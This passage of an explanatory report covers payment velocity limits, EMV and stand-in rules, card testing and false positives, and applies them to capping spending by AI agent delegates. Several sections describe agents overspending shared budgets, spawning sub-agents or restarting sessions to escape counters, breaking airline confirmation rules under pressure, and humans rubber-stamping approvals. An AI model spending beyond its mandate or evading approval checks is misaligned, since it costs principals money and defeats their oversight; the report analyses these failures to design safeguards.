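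Firms that use the new freedom have to consider the effect on vulnerable customers and tell customers clearly about any change. The law firm Lewis Silkin says in its summary of the FCA's guidance that firms should also monitor their contactless fraud rate, because a significant rise could mean they are exempting payments that aren't low risk. A firm can still judge risk by the number or total value of payments since the last authentication, which the old velocity limit capped, but it no longer has to.

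The FCA's argument about refunds is weaker for AI delegates. The provider normally bears the loss when a thief taps a stolen card, because the payment is plainly unauthorised. But if a delegate with a valid mandate buys the wrong thing, the principal may have to bear the loss, which would give the provider less reason to set a careful limit.

The FCA also wants firms to consider letting customers set their own limits. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* notes that many high street banks already allow this. But industry feedback to the FCA suggests that fewer than 1% of customers who can change their limit do so. If users of AI agents behave similarly, nearly all agents will run on the supplier's default limit.

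### Stand-in processing

Sometimes the terminal is connected but the issuer's system is down. The card network then approves or declines the payment in the issuer's place, which the industry calls stand-in processing. The Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* dates the practice to the start of Visa's network. Issuers set the rules in advance, including how many transactions the network may approve.

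Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) requires card issuers to use its stand-in processing service. If an issuer answers too late, the payment goes to this service or to another provider the issuer has named. The issuer is liable for everything Mastercard approves in its absence. It can raise the daily limits on these approvals but can't set them below Mastercard's defaults. An issuer worried about fraud might prefer to approve nothing during an outage, but then its customers couldn't use their cards.

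Many issuers set strict rules, according to Visa's *Smarter STIP*. Visa approved 67% of payments under these rules, while issuers approved an average of 93% when they were available. In February 2019 a large Canadian processor went down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments. In October 2020 Visa introduced a machine-learning model that predicts an issuer's decision from its past decisions. Its predictions matched the issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time.

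A daily stand-in limit gives the cardholder a new allowance every day of a long outage. The upper limit on an EMV card doesn't renew daily, so it is the better model for limiting an AI agent whose principal might be out of reach for a week.

### Two limits for an AI delegate

A principal could give her delegate the same pair of limits. After n purchases, the payment software asks her to review them. If she approves, the count restarts, and if she refuses, the delegate stops. If she doesn't answer, the delegate may make m more purchases from a small reserve and then has to wait for her. With a per-transaction limit of P:

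Largest loss between approvals = (n + m) × P

Suppose n is 10, m is 5 and P is $40. The delegate can then spend at most $600 without an approval, so a principal who goes away for ten days risks $600 instead of $6,000. The limit also stops legitimate work. A delegate that orders supplies for a busy office might make its fifteenth purchase before lunch on the first day and buy nothing more for the rest of her trip.

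A payment terminal can detect within seconds whether it can reach the issuer, but a principal who hasn't answered may only be in a meeting. The software therefore needs a rule for how long to wait before it releases the reserve. With no wait, a delegate that makes one purchase a minute would use up the reserve of five extra purchases within five minutes of the request. With a two-hour wait, a request sent at 9:10 gives the principal until 11:10 to say no. The reserve could also cover some urgent purchases while she is asleep, although urgency raises its own problems.

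The size of the reserve should depend on how disruptive a stoppage would be. Under Mastercard's rules, the issuer pays for mistakes made in its absence, and here the principal would normally bear the consequences of mistakes made in hers. If she wouldn't mind returning to find the delegate idle, m can be zero.

The software that enforces the limits should keep the count, because AI agents often begin a new session with no record of the last one. If the count were stored in the session, a delegate that crashed and restarted after every ninth purchase would never have to ask for fresh approval. If the software can't find the count, it should treat both limits as exceeded, as an EMV terminal does.

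The EBA's rule about restarting the count is also useful here. An approval should renew the allowance only of the delegate whose purchases the principal has just reviewed. The allowance should not renew when she confirms a purchase of her own or approves another delegate's work. The delegate also should not be able to approve its own renewal.

The request has to tell her what she is approving. The European Commission's regulation requires strong authentication of an internet payment to show the payer the amount and the recipient, and any change to either cancels the approval. For a batch of payments, the approval covers a specific total and specific recipients. A request for a delegate could similarly list the seller and price of each of the ten purchases, along with the total. It should also make clear what happens next. The bank that asked the EBA about restarting the count admitted that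 customers who exceeded its offline limit got a standard refusal, with no hint that paying with a PIN would work.

A limit on the number of purchases works badly when they are tiny. Srivastava and Paul measured a median of $0.007 for agents' payments, and at that size a limit of ten purchases would interrupt the principal after every seven cents. A limit on value works better. If the software requires her approval after every $20, the delegate can make about 2,900 such payments between reviews, and a review that costs a dollar of her time adds 5% to the spending. She could use both, applying the value limit to data purchases and the number limit to ordinary shopping.

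### Approvals that nobody reads

All of this assumes that the principal is attentive. A contactless limit depends much less on attention, because a thief who doesn't know the PIN fails the check however careless the cardholder is. With a delegate, there is often no thief and the principal gives the approval herself, so the only protection is her noticing that a purchase is wrong.

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

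In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

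Anthropic was testing its own product and had an alternative to promote. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a principal spending her own money. But a destructive command is easier to recognise than a flight booked for the wrong date. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Suppose a principal catches a bad batch of purchases as often as the testers caught a dangerous command, and everything her delegate buys is a mistake. If she catches a fraction q of the batches, the delegate completes an average of 1/q batches before she stops it. With ten $40 purchases per batch, a 13.6% catch rate means about seven batches and an average loss of about $2,900. A 5% rate means 20 batches and $8,000. The formula for the largest loss still holds between approvals, but each careless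 approval lets the delegate spend another $400.

Asking for approval less often reduces losses only if the principal catches a much larger share of the bad purchases. If the software asks about every $40 purchase and she catches only 5% of the bad ones, she loses an average of $800. If it asks after every ten purchases, she loses less only if she catches more than half of the bad batches. She might, because ten orders for the same printer cartridge look odder in a list than one at a time. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and concludes that they examine plans more closely. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so 39% isn't the share of errors they catch.

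The stronger reason to ask less often is that people who get too many approval requests turn them off, and then they catch nothing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests disabled.

Software can do some of the checking instead. In the same experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring a person to approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A payment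 system could likewise ask the principal for fresh approval early when its checks keep refusing what the delegate tries to buy.

Software that learns from a principal's past approvals, as Visa's model learns from issuers, would be a poor substitute for fresh approval. If she has approved 97% of requests without reading them, a program that approves everything would match 97% of her decisions.

Random selection might make better use of her attention. The software could pick two or three of every ten purchases, favouring expensive ones as EMV terminals do, for her to compare with what she wanted. She would miss any mistakes in the other purchases, but reading three entries carefully could still catch more than glancing at ten.

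Whichever method she uses, the principal should keep a time-based cap that her approvals don't reset. The cap of $600 per rolling 24 hours would then still hold even if she approved everything without reading it.

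## Split payments, multiple cards and parallel agents

A cap of $600 per rolling 24 hours limits only the payments that the software adds together. If a principal gives her delegate three cards, each with its own $600 cap, the delegate can spend $1,800 in a day without exceeding any cap. The formulas for the largest loss cover one counter at a time, so to find her largest total loss, she has to add the results for every counter the delegate can spend through.

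### Choosing a counter key

A velocity limit applies to a counter key, which can be a card, an account, a merchant, a device, an agent or a principal. Payments with different keys count toward separate totals, even if the same person made them.

A velocity limit can miss activity if its key is too narrow. The filters described in *Transaction Filters*, a manual from the payment processor PaynetEasy, normally keep a separate count for each merchant account, even when one company owns several. If someone uses a card twice at account A and three times at account B, the filters count 2 and 3, so a limit of four payments would not stop the card even though it has been used five times. The company has to ask for a combined count.

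A wider key helps only if the software knows everything that belongs under it. Tesco Bank's fraud analysis system worked by account, not by card, according to a law firm's summary, *The UK FCA's first fine in respect of a cyber-attack*. Payments on cards that the bank had replaced did not go through the system. The FCA fined the bank £16.4 million after attackers exploited its weaknesses in 2016. A delegate's account could have the same gap if an old card or login still worked after the principal had replaced it.

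Issuers can use several keys at once. Cross River's software checks the velocity limits on both the card and the account. If the principal sets a daily cap of $600 on the account as well as on each card, total spending on the three cards is limited to $600 a day.

### Card testing

Thieves who buy or steal card numbers in bulk often don't know which ones still work, so they try many of them with small payments. This is called card testing. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) describes one or two payments per account, often below $10. Hui and Verdurmen (2016) say in a presentation for Visa, *Protect the Payment System from Account Testing and Fraudulent Authorizations*, that testers usually make one attempt per account, rarely more than two, and never ten. Testing like this would not exceed a limit of five payments a day on each card.

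Suppose a thief tests 600 cards from one issuer at three shops. He uses ten devices and tries 20 cards from each device at each shop. The highest count depends on the key:

| Counter key | Who keeps the count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Issuer | 1 |
| Device | Shop | 20 |
| Shop | Shop or its acquirer | 200 |
| Card-number range | Issuer | 600 |

Visa says card testers typically focus on a single card-number range, a block of numbers that begin with the same digits, which identify the issuer. An issuer that watches the range can therefore see a surge even though every card in it looks normal. Shops can't see one another's payments, but they can see where attempts come from. Visa advises them to count attempts by internet address, device and email address, and J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* adds billing details.

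A busy shop processes many honest payments, so Hui and Verdurmen recommend setting its limit above the normal peak. Refusals are a clearer sign of testing than the number of payments, since issuers approve only 15% to 30% of test payments. Reversals, which cancel an authorisation, are another sign. In one case the presentation mentions, 40% of the approved or attempted tests were reversed. A counter that subtracts cancelled payments, as Adyen's does, would leave out those tests, so Visa also advises merchants to watch for a rise in reversals.

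Counting wrong guesses per card works well against a thief who has one card number and guesses its three-digit security code. If the issuer blocks the card after five wrong codes, the thief has a 0.5% chance of success. But the count has to cover every shop. Researchers at Newcastle University found that Visa's network allowed unlimited guesses spread across many websites, while Mastercard's central check detected such guessing in fewer than ten tries, according to iTnews' *Distributed guessing attack could reveal Visa card details*.

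A counter key restricts an attacker only if a new key is hard to get. A thief with thousands of stolen card numbers can use a new one for every payment. A limit on each running copy of an AI delegate has the same weakness. If the limit is $100 per copy, a delegate that starts 50 copies can spend $5,000. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* avoids this by attaching the budget for extra permissions to the owner's chain of credentials, so that new sub-agents draw on their parent's budget instead of getting their own.

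Small errors spread across many principals' agents can also resemble card testing, and no principal could detect the pattern alone. If a faulty update made 10,000 people's agents each buy one unwanted $40 item, the losses would total $400,000, but only one ordinary purchase would count toward each principal's limit. The agents' supplier could detect the pattern by counting purchases across all its customers, much as a card issuer monitors a range of card numbers.

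### Payments just below a threshold

Another way around a limit is to keep each payment slightly below it. Chip-card terminals have this problem with the floor limit, the amount at which a payment should always go online to the issuer. If the floor limit is $100, a cashier can avoid this step by ringing up a $180 coat as two $90 sales. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3* (2022), which also specifies the chip card's velocity check, calls these split sales.

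To catch split payments, a terminal can keep a log of the payments it has approved. When a card is used again, the terminal adds the amount of that card's latest logged payment to the current one. If the sum is $100 or more, the terminal treats the payment as over the floor limit. If a card is used for two $90 sales, the second brings the sum to $180, so the terminal tries to contact the issuer.

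This check adds each payment only to the one before it. If the cashier splits the coat into four sales of $45, each sum is at most $90 and the terminal never reacts. A rolling total for the card would reach $135 at the third sale. The log is also optional and covers only one terminal, so a customer who moves to another till starts again from zero.

The terminal's random selection can also catch payments just below the floor limit. Suppose the threshold is $40, the floor limit is $100, and the chance of selection rises from 10% at the threshold to 70% at the floor limit. An $85 payment is three quarters of the way between them, so its chance of selection is:

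10% + (70% − 10%) × (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 55%

A thief who makes one $85 payment after another has about a 9% chance of getting three past this check. On average, he spends about $70 before the terminal selects a payment. He does better with smaller amounts. At $40 per payment, the chance of selection is only 10%, so he makes an average of nine payments, worth $360, before the terminal selects one.

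The limit on consecutive offline payments covers this weakness. If the card allows six, a thief making $40 payments can spend at most $240 offline, even if random selection never picks one of them. Random selection is therefore most useful against a few large payments, while the limit is most useful against many small ones.

A delegate may split purchases without trying to evade a limit. Suppose its principal wants to approve every purchase of $100 or more, and it orders $240 of office supplies one item at a time. It may never have to ask for her approval. The payment software could add up purchases from the same seller, or for the same task, over a rolling 24-hour period and ask her when the total reaches $100.

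These checks should run outside the delegate's own software. EMVCo doesn't require them on terminals the cardholder controls, and a delegate that runs its own checkout is in much the same position as that cardholder.

### Delegates that spend at the same moment

A principal can run several delegates at once, and a delegate can start sub-agents, which are further AI agents that do parts of its work. Two of their payments can pass the same check, just like simultaneous purchases by one delegate, and the error can also leave the counter wrong. If $100 of a shared budget remains and delegates A and B each try to spend $80, events can happen in this order:

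1. The software reads the balance for A and finds $100.
2. It reads the balance for B and also finds $100.
3. It approves A's payment and stores a new balance of $20.
4. It approves B's payment and stores a new balance of $20.

The delegates have spent $160. The balance should be $60 below zero, but the counter shows $20 left, and the software would approve another $15 purchase.

A reservation prevents this if the software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. The software reserves $80 for A before it considers B's request, then refuses B because only $20 is left. If A's final price is $72, the software returns the other $8 to the budget. Wang's payment protocol uses this kind of reservation.

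*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each one checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and together exceed it, even though each agent's own spending is under the limit.

Showing agents their shared total reduces overruns but does not prevent them. Heng gave teams of three agents a combined budget of 20 commands for a task. Without a live count, teams exceeded the budget in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands, with a median of 70. With a live count, the median fell to 29, but teams still exceeded the budget in four of five runs. When the software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and the teams made about as much progress as before. The experiment covered only one task, with five runs per design, and it counted commands rather than purchases. Still, a principal would be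 unwise to rely on agents to stay within a shared limit just because they can see the total.

The software also has to count the actions that the limit is meant to control. In Heng's first round of tests, the enforced limit made no difference because it applied to entries in an internal ledger rather than to commands, of which the teams issued between 22 and 67.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, found a similar difference between stating a rule and enforcing it. Concordat is software that offers an AI agent only the actions its rules currently allow. In one test, simulated airline customers pressed agents to change bookings without the confirmation the airline required. Ordinary agents running on GPT-4.1 made such changes in 13 of 50 tasks. Agents under Concordat made none, partly because the software and the test used the same definition of confirmation. The 13 violations are better evidence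 of the difference, since the ordinary agents had the rule in their instructions.

Concordat also makes each agent take one action at a time, so each action starts from the result of the previous one. This prevents race conditions between an agent's own actions but slows the agent. Multiple agents still need a shared counter or separate budgets.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Sometimes the software reserves money, sends a payment and never gets a reply. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show how things go wrong if the software then waits a while and releases the reservation.

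In one example, a coordinating agent is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A also sends a payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and passes A's allowance to B, which pays again. Then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget for two.

Zhu and Wang's design keeps the allowance reserved until the software has proof that the payment went through or no longer can. Without that proof, the software can write off the allowance but can't reuse it. Each payment has a fixed identifier, so if a worker resends the request, the payment service recognises it as the same one. In tests with crashes, lost connections and repeated messages, the design stayed within the budget. The tests used local software, so they don't show how well real payment services would supply the proof.

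PaynetEasy offers merchants a weaker safeguard. Its software can refuse new payments from a card for up to an hour while the outcome of the last one is unknown. After that, the card can be used again even if the first payment is still unresolved. The time limit makes sense at a checkout, where an hour is a long time for a customer to wait. A longer reservation is usually less of a problem for a delegate, because it can still spend the rest of its budget. If $80 of its last $100 is reserved, it can still spend $20.

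### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Suppose a delegate with a $300 budget starts three sub-agents and gives each a copy of its mandate. Each sub-agent can then spend up to $300, so together they could spend $900. Zhu and Wang identify this gap in AIP, a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another. AIP can attach a dollar ceiling to each authorisation, and agents can lower it as they pass authority on. But the ceiling does not fall with each purchase, so other software has to add up the spending.

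Dividing the budget solves this. When a Concordat agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the software subtracts the sub-agent's budget from the agent's own. An agent with $300 could give three sub-agents $80 each and keep $60. Even if the sub-agents divide their budgets further, the total stays at $300. A sub-agent also can't have an unlimited budget if its parent's budget is limited.

The subtraction needs careful checks. An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so a delegate with $100 could have given a sub-agent −$50 and ended up with $150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Zhu and Wang describe another mistake that can occur when two agents hand work to the same specialist. If both pass on a claim to the same $50, adding the claims together would wrongly let the specialist spend $100 instead of $50.

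Fixed shares can leave money unused when another agent needs it. If three sub-agents have $30 each and one needs a $50 tool, the software refuses the purchase even though the other two have $60 between them that they may never use. A shared balance avoids this but lets whichever agent asks first take most of the money. When Khan ran four sub-agents on one shared budget of five cents, they stayed within it, but one made 11 calls to an AI model and another made only two.

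Heng also tried fixed shares, giving one agent 14 commands and another six. The team stayed within the budget in all five runs and completed the task in four, compared with two under the shared limit. The two designs had different rules for approving work, so the fixed shares may not explain the difference.

Fixed shares have a clearer advantage when two agents lose contact with each other. Neither agent can then tell whether the other has already spent the last $20, so the software can't let both draw on it. Zhu and Wang show that the agents can keep working safely only if each already has money that no one else can spend. A parent agent could give each sub-agent a small share at first, keep most of the budget itself and top up those that need more, as long as it can reach them.

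### Budget overruns in agent software

Khan's *Token Budgets* mainly catalogues what happens when agent software lacks a working limit. Most of the overspending was on AI model usage, which is billed by the token (a short piece of text), rather than on shopping.

Khan chose 21 open-source projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share software and report faults. Each had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a report of excessive costs. Khan then searched the fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110:

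| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed budget overruns | 63 |
| Missing or broken limits acknowledged by developers | 28 |
| Requests for a budget feature | 14 |
| Borderline cases | 5 |

A second person classified the cases independently and agreed with the first about 89% of the time. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Khan found no case in which developers had fixed a fault before it cost a user money.

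The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having reported the problem and there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble. It also omits commercial products whose fault reports are private. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12. That makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern, but it doesn't give a rate per agent or per purchase.

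In 11 of the 110 cases, the fault arose when one agent handed work to several others. Khan's comparison of locked and unlocked counters reproduced it with three sub-agents that called an AI model at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the software couldn't determine this in advance, so the careful designs set aside an estimated 31 units per call.

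| Design | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to proceed | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in three, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in three, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents found enough money in the budget before any of them recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. Dividing the budget among them prevented this as reliably as a lock did. If the divided budget is written in Rust, the compiler also rejects any program that tries to use the same share twice, so the limit doesn't depend on the programmer remembering to add a lock. A correct lock in Python limits spending just as well.

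Khan ran the model in a nearly predictable mode, so the 30 runs were almost copies of one another, and the result of 30 out of 30 is weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be. The test shows how the fault works and how to prevent it, but not how often it occurs in practice. With a budget of 69 units or more, the unlocked counter would have caused no overspending.

### The cost of reserving too much

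In the same test, both controls also blocked work that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units. But two reservations of 31 come to 62, so the locked counters allowed only one sub-agent to proceed. Dividing the budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, which was less than the estimate, so none could start. A principal who checked only for overspending would have rated the divided budget a complete success, even though no sub-agent ran.

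Khan's standard estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. For a business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, Khan calculates that reservations would tie up about $3,000 to cover $500 of spending. This matters most for prepaid accounts, where the business must supply the money in advance. An estimate adjusted using earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call.

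Large reservations can also leave the last part of a budget unspent. In another of Khan's tests, an agent with a five-cent budget completed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the average reservation was slightly larger than 0.96 cents, so the software refused the other 18 tasks.

Most shop purchases have a known price, which the software can reserve exactly. Hotels, restaurants and services that bill by use are harder, because the final charge may be higher than the estimate. Suppose a delegate has $300 to spend on restaurant bookings that will probably cost $40 each. If the software reserves $100 per booking, the delegate can have only three open at a time, although seven would probably fit. Reserving $40 would allow seven, but one expensive meal could push the total over $300. The principal has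 to decide whether a refused booking or an overrun would be worse.

### Which payments must share a counter

A principal needs one overall limit on everything that spends her money, including all her cards, accounts, delegates and sub-agents. Each delegate can still have its own smaller limit. The overall limit should also count orders that suppliers have not yet billed.

Purchases from separate budgets should also count toward a shared limit if they can cause her the same loss. Suppose one delegate manages her travel and another organises her conferences, and both book a nonrefundable room for the same night. Each booking is within that delegate's budget. A shared limit of one room per night would stop the second booking, but a shared dollar limit might not.

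An issuer usually sees only the payments on its own cards. If the principal uses two issuers and wants to limit her delegates to a total of $500 a day, neither issuer can enforce that limit alone. She could route every payment through one wallet that keeps the shared counter, or divide the budget in advance, with a $300 limit at one issuer and $200 at the other. Dividing it means the issuers don't need to communicate, but a delegate that had used up the $300 couldn't spend what was left of the $200 unless it also had the other card.

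## False positives and repeated attempts

A single limit across all of a principal's cards and delegates stops more bad spending, but it also blocks more legitimate payments. A legitimate payment that a control flags or blocks is a false positive. Even good rules produce many false positives because fraud is rare.

### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 card payments is fraudulent, and an issuer's rule flags 60% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the rule flags 60 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate payments, which is about 17 false positives for each fraud it catches. A flagged payment therefore has less than a 6% chance of being fraudulent.

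In general, if p is the fraudulent share of payments, t is the share of fraud that the rule catches, and f is the share of legitimate payments that it flags:

False positives per fraud caught = f × (1 − p) / (t × p)

Catching more fraud improves this ratio much less than cutting f does. A rule that caught every fraud and still flagged 1% of legitimate payments would produce ten false positives per fraud. Cutting f to 0.1% brings the ratio down from 17 to less than 2.

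Fraud can be far rarer than 1 in 1,000. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, studied about 904 million payments that customers of the Spanish bank BBVA made over three years. The bank had 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use, or about one for every 7,350 payments. With so little fraud, the same rule would flag about 120 legitimate payments for each fraud it caught. (The real ratio would be somewhat lower, because some frauds go unreported.)

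An issuer's fraud team can investigate a flagged payment before deciding what to do, but a velocity limit refuses the payment on the spot, so each false positive blocks a legitimate purchase. A customer who is furnishing a new flat or doing all her Christmas shopping in one afternoon may make about as many payments as a thief would.

### The price of each error

Suppose the rule above is a limit of five purchases a day, and the issuer considers lowering it to three. The lower limit catches 75 of the 100 frauds instead of 60, but it refuses 4% of legitimate payments instead of 1%. That makes 3,996 false positives, or 53 per fraud caught. The change is worse than this average suggests, because it catches 15 more frauds but refuses 2,997 more legitimate payments, about 200 for each extra fraud caught.

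Whether that is too many depends on what each error costs. Wedge and colleagues priced both from the issuer's side. A missed fraud costs the issuer the full amount, because it refunds the customer. A false positive costs much less. They assumed that half of the refused customers would succeed on a second try. For the other half, the issuer loses its interchange fee (the share of each sale that the merchant's bank pays to the issuer), which they put at 1.75%. So on a €100 payment:

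Cost of a missed fraud = €100

Cost of a false positive = 0.5 × 1.75% × €100 = €0.875

If all payments are the same size, the issuer breaks even at about 114 false positives per fraud caught. The limit of five purchases produces only 17 per fraud caught, so it is well worth having. Lowering the limit to three isn't worthwhile, because each extra fraud caught costs the issuer about €175 in lost fees. At BBVA's rate of reported fraud, the issuer would lose a little money even with the limit of five.

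These prices don't include the harm to customers and merchants. Wedge and colleagues cite a 2015 Javelin Strategy & Research report that found that 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined then shopped less at that merchant, and 32% stopped shopping there. The same report estimated blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because a merchant who loses a sale still has the goods, and some of the shoppers presumably paid another way. But an issuer that counts only its own fees will set its limits too low for customers and merchants.

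The principal of an AI delegate has to set her own prices. If a faulty delegate can use up one full daily allowance before she stops it, then:

Yearly cost of a cap = (refusals × cost of each) + (chance of a bad run × cap)

The table uses invented figures and assumes each refused purchase causes her $5 of trouble. The last two columns give the total cost if the chance of one bad run in the year is 1% or 10%.

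| Daily cap | Legitimate purchases refused in a year | Total at 1% | Total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 15 | $77.00 | $95.00 |
| $500 | 2 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| $1,000 | 0.5 | $12.50 | $102.50 |
| $2,000 | 0.1 | $20.50 | $200.50 |

The best cap is $1,000 for a principal with a reliable delegate and $500 for one with an unreliable delegate. If a refusal costs $1, perhaps because the delegate can place the order the next morning, the best cap for the unreliable delegate falls to $200. A delegate that buys office paper can therefore have a tighter cap than a person at a till, even if the two are equally likely to go wrong.

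### The BBVA study

An issuer can also reduce one error without increasing the other by improving the rule itself. Wedge and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and BBVA, tried to do this by comparing each payment with the card's history.

Their software generated 237 features for each payment. Some described the payment, and more than 100 described patterns in the card's past use, such as the average amount, the average time between payments and the number of countries. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of fraud.

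They compared it with the risk scores from the machine-learning system that the bank BBVA was using at the time. They didn't know exactly how that system worked, but they knew it used only the details of the current payment, not the card's history, and thought it was probably a neural network.

The first version of the new model cut false positives from 289,124 to 53,592 in a test on 1.852 million payments, but the estimated total cost of false positives and missed frauds rose from about €445,000 to €678,000. The model missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's system, but the frauds it missed averaged €122 instead of €26.

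The researchers then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount before deciding what to flag, so that a 10% chance of fraud on a €1,000 payment counted as much as a 50% chance on a €200 payment. False positives rose to 133,254, still 54% fewer than BBVA's, but the total cost fell to about €255,000, an estimated saving of €190,000 compared with BBVA's system. Choosing between the two versions by false positives alone would have meant picking the one that cost €423,000 more.

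The test used only cards with fraud at some point in their history. About 1 in 43 payments on those cards was fraudulent, compared with 1 in 7,350 across the bank. The final model produced about 3.5 false positives per fraud caught in the test. With the same error rates on all of BBVA's payments, it would have produced about 600 per fraud caught, so the bank would have needed a much stricter threshold before refusing any payments. Most of the payments outside the test were on cards with no fraud to catch. The test covered a tiny fraction of the bank's payments, but it doesn't follow that the annual saving would be much larger than €190,000, as Wedge and colleagues expected.

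The saving is also a 2017 result, measured against a system that ignored past behaviour. Fraud systems now commonly count past behaviour, as Adyen's velocity rules do, so a bank or processor today would probably start from a better baseline than BBVA did. A newer difficulty is software that acts in the customer's name. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent does in her account, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources at banks. Features such as the usual hour of purchase help distinguish a cardholder from a thief, but they may also make purchases by her own agent look unusual.

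### Limits relative to past spending

A fixed cap treats all customers alike, so it mostly refuses payments from people who spend a lot. FICO, which sells the fraud-scoring software Falcon to banks, reports in *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* that the highest-spending 20% of accounts made nearly 50% of transactions and 70% of spending by value. They also accounted for about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments.

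This figure comes from a vendor and covers automated fraud rules in general, not just velocity limits. High spenders' payments were only about 30% more likely per dollar to be wrongly declined than everyone else's, but high spenders had 12 times as much wrongly declined per account. A bank that wants to keep its best customers will care about the per-account figure.

FICO's remedy was to approve a high spender's payment automatically if its fraud score was very low, unless there was another good reason to decline it, such as a wrong PIN. FICO estimated that this would bring in about $1.8 million a year on a representative set of accounts, and acknowledged that the bank would also approve more fraud.

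A simpler way to adapt a velocity limit is to set it at a multiple of what the customer usually spends. Suppose one customer spends about $40 a day and another about $900. A fixed daily limit of $500 would let a thief spend more than 12 times the first customer's usual amount, but would block some of the second customer's payments on an ordinary day. A limit of three times the usual amount would be $120 for the first customer and $2,700 for the second. The second customer would have fewer payments refused but could lose more to a thief, so the issuer still needs a fixed ceiling on the relative limit.

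The ceiling matters even more if the limit adjusts automatically. Suppose the software sets a delegate's daily limit at three times its average daily spending over the last 30 days. A delegate that has been spending $40 a day has a limit of $120. A fault then makes it spend its full limit every day. Each day's spending raises the average, which raises the next day's limit. After 30 days the limit is about $1,436 a day, and the delegate has spent more than $14,000 without ever exceeding its limit.

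Updating the average only once a month would slow this down, and the limit would triple to $360 only after the first month. The BBVA study suggests that slow updates reduce accuracy only slightly for human customers. When the researchers recalculated the behavioural features only once every 35 days, the model still saved about €123,000. A safer method for delegates is to calculate the average only from purchases that the principal has reviewed. The faulty delegate's limit would then stay at $120 until she had reviewed its purchases.

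A new delegate has no spending history, and the principal's history is a poor guide to what is normal for the delegate. If she usually buys things at lunchtime from four or five shops, an order for printer parts at 3 a.m. from a new supplier looks like theft on her card but may be normal for her delegate. Giving the delegate its own card, with a low fixed cap at first, lets the issuer build a separate history for each.

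### What a merchant may do after a refusal

A customer whose card is declined often tries again. That is sensible if the issuer's computer was down and pointless if she has closed the account. Card networks therefore sort declines by whether a retry could succeed. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* describes Visa's four categories:

- Category 1: the issuer will never approve the payment, for example because the card is stolen or the cardholder has revoked permission for repeat charges.
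- Category 2: the issuer can't approve it now but might later. The customer may lack funds, the issuer's system may be down, or the payment may exceed a velocity limit.
- Category 3: some detail is wrong, such as the expiry date, PIN or security code.
- Category 4: everything else, mostly technical codes that mean little to a merchant.

A merchant must never retry a category 1 decline on the same card. It may retry other declines, but after a limited number of attempts the network charges a fee for each further one.

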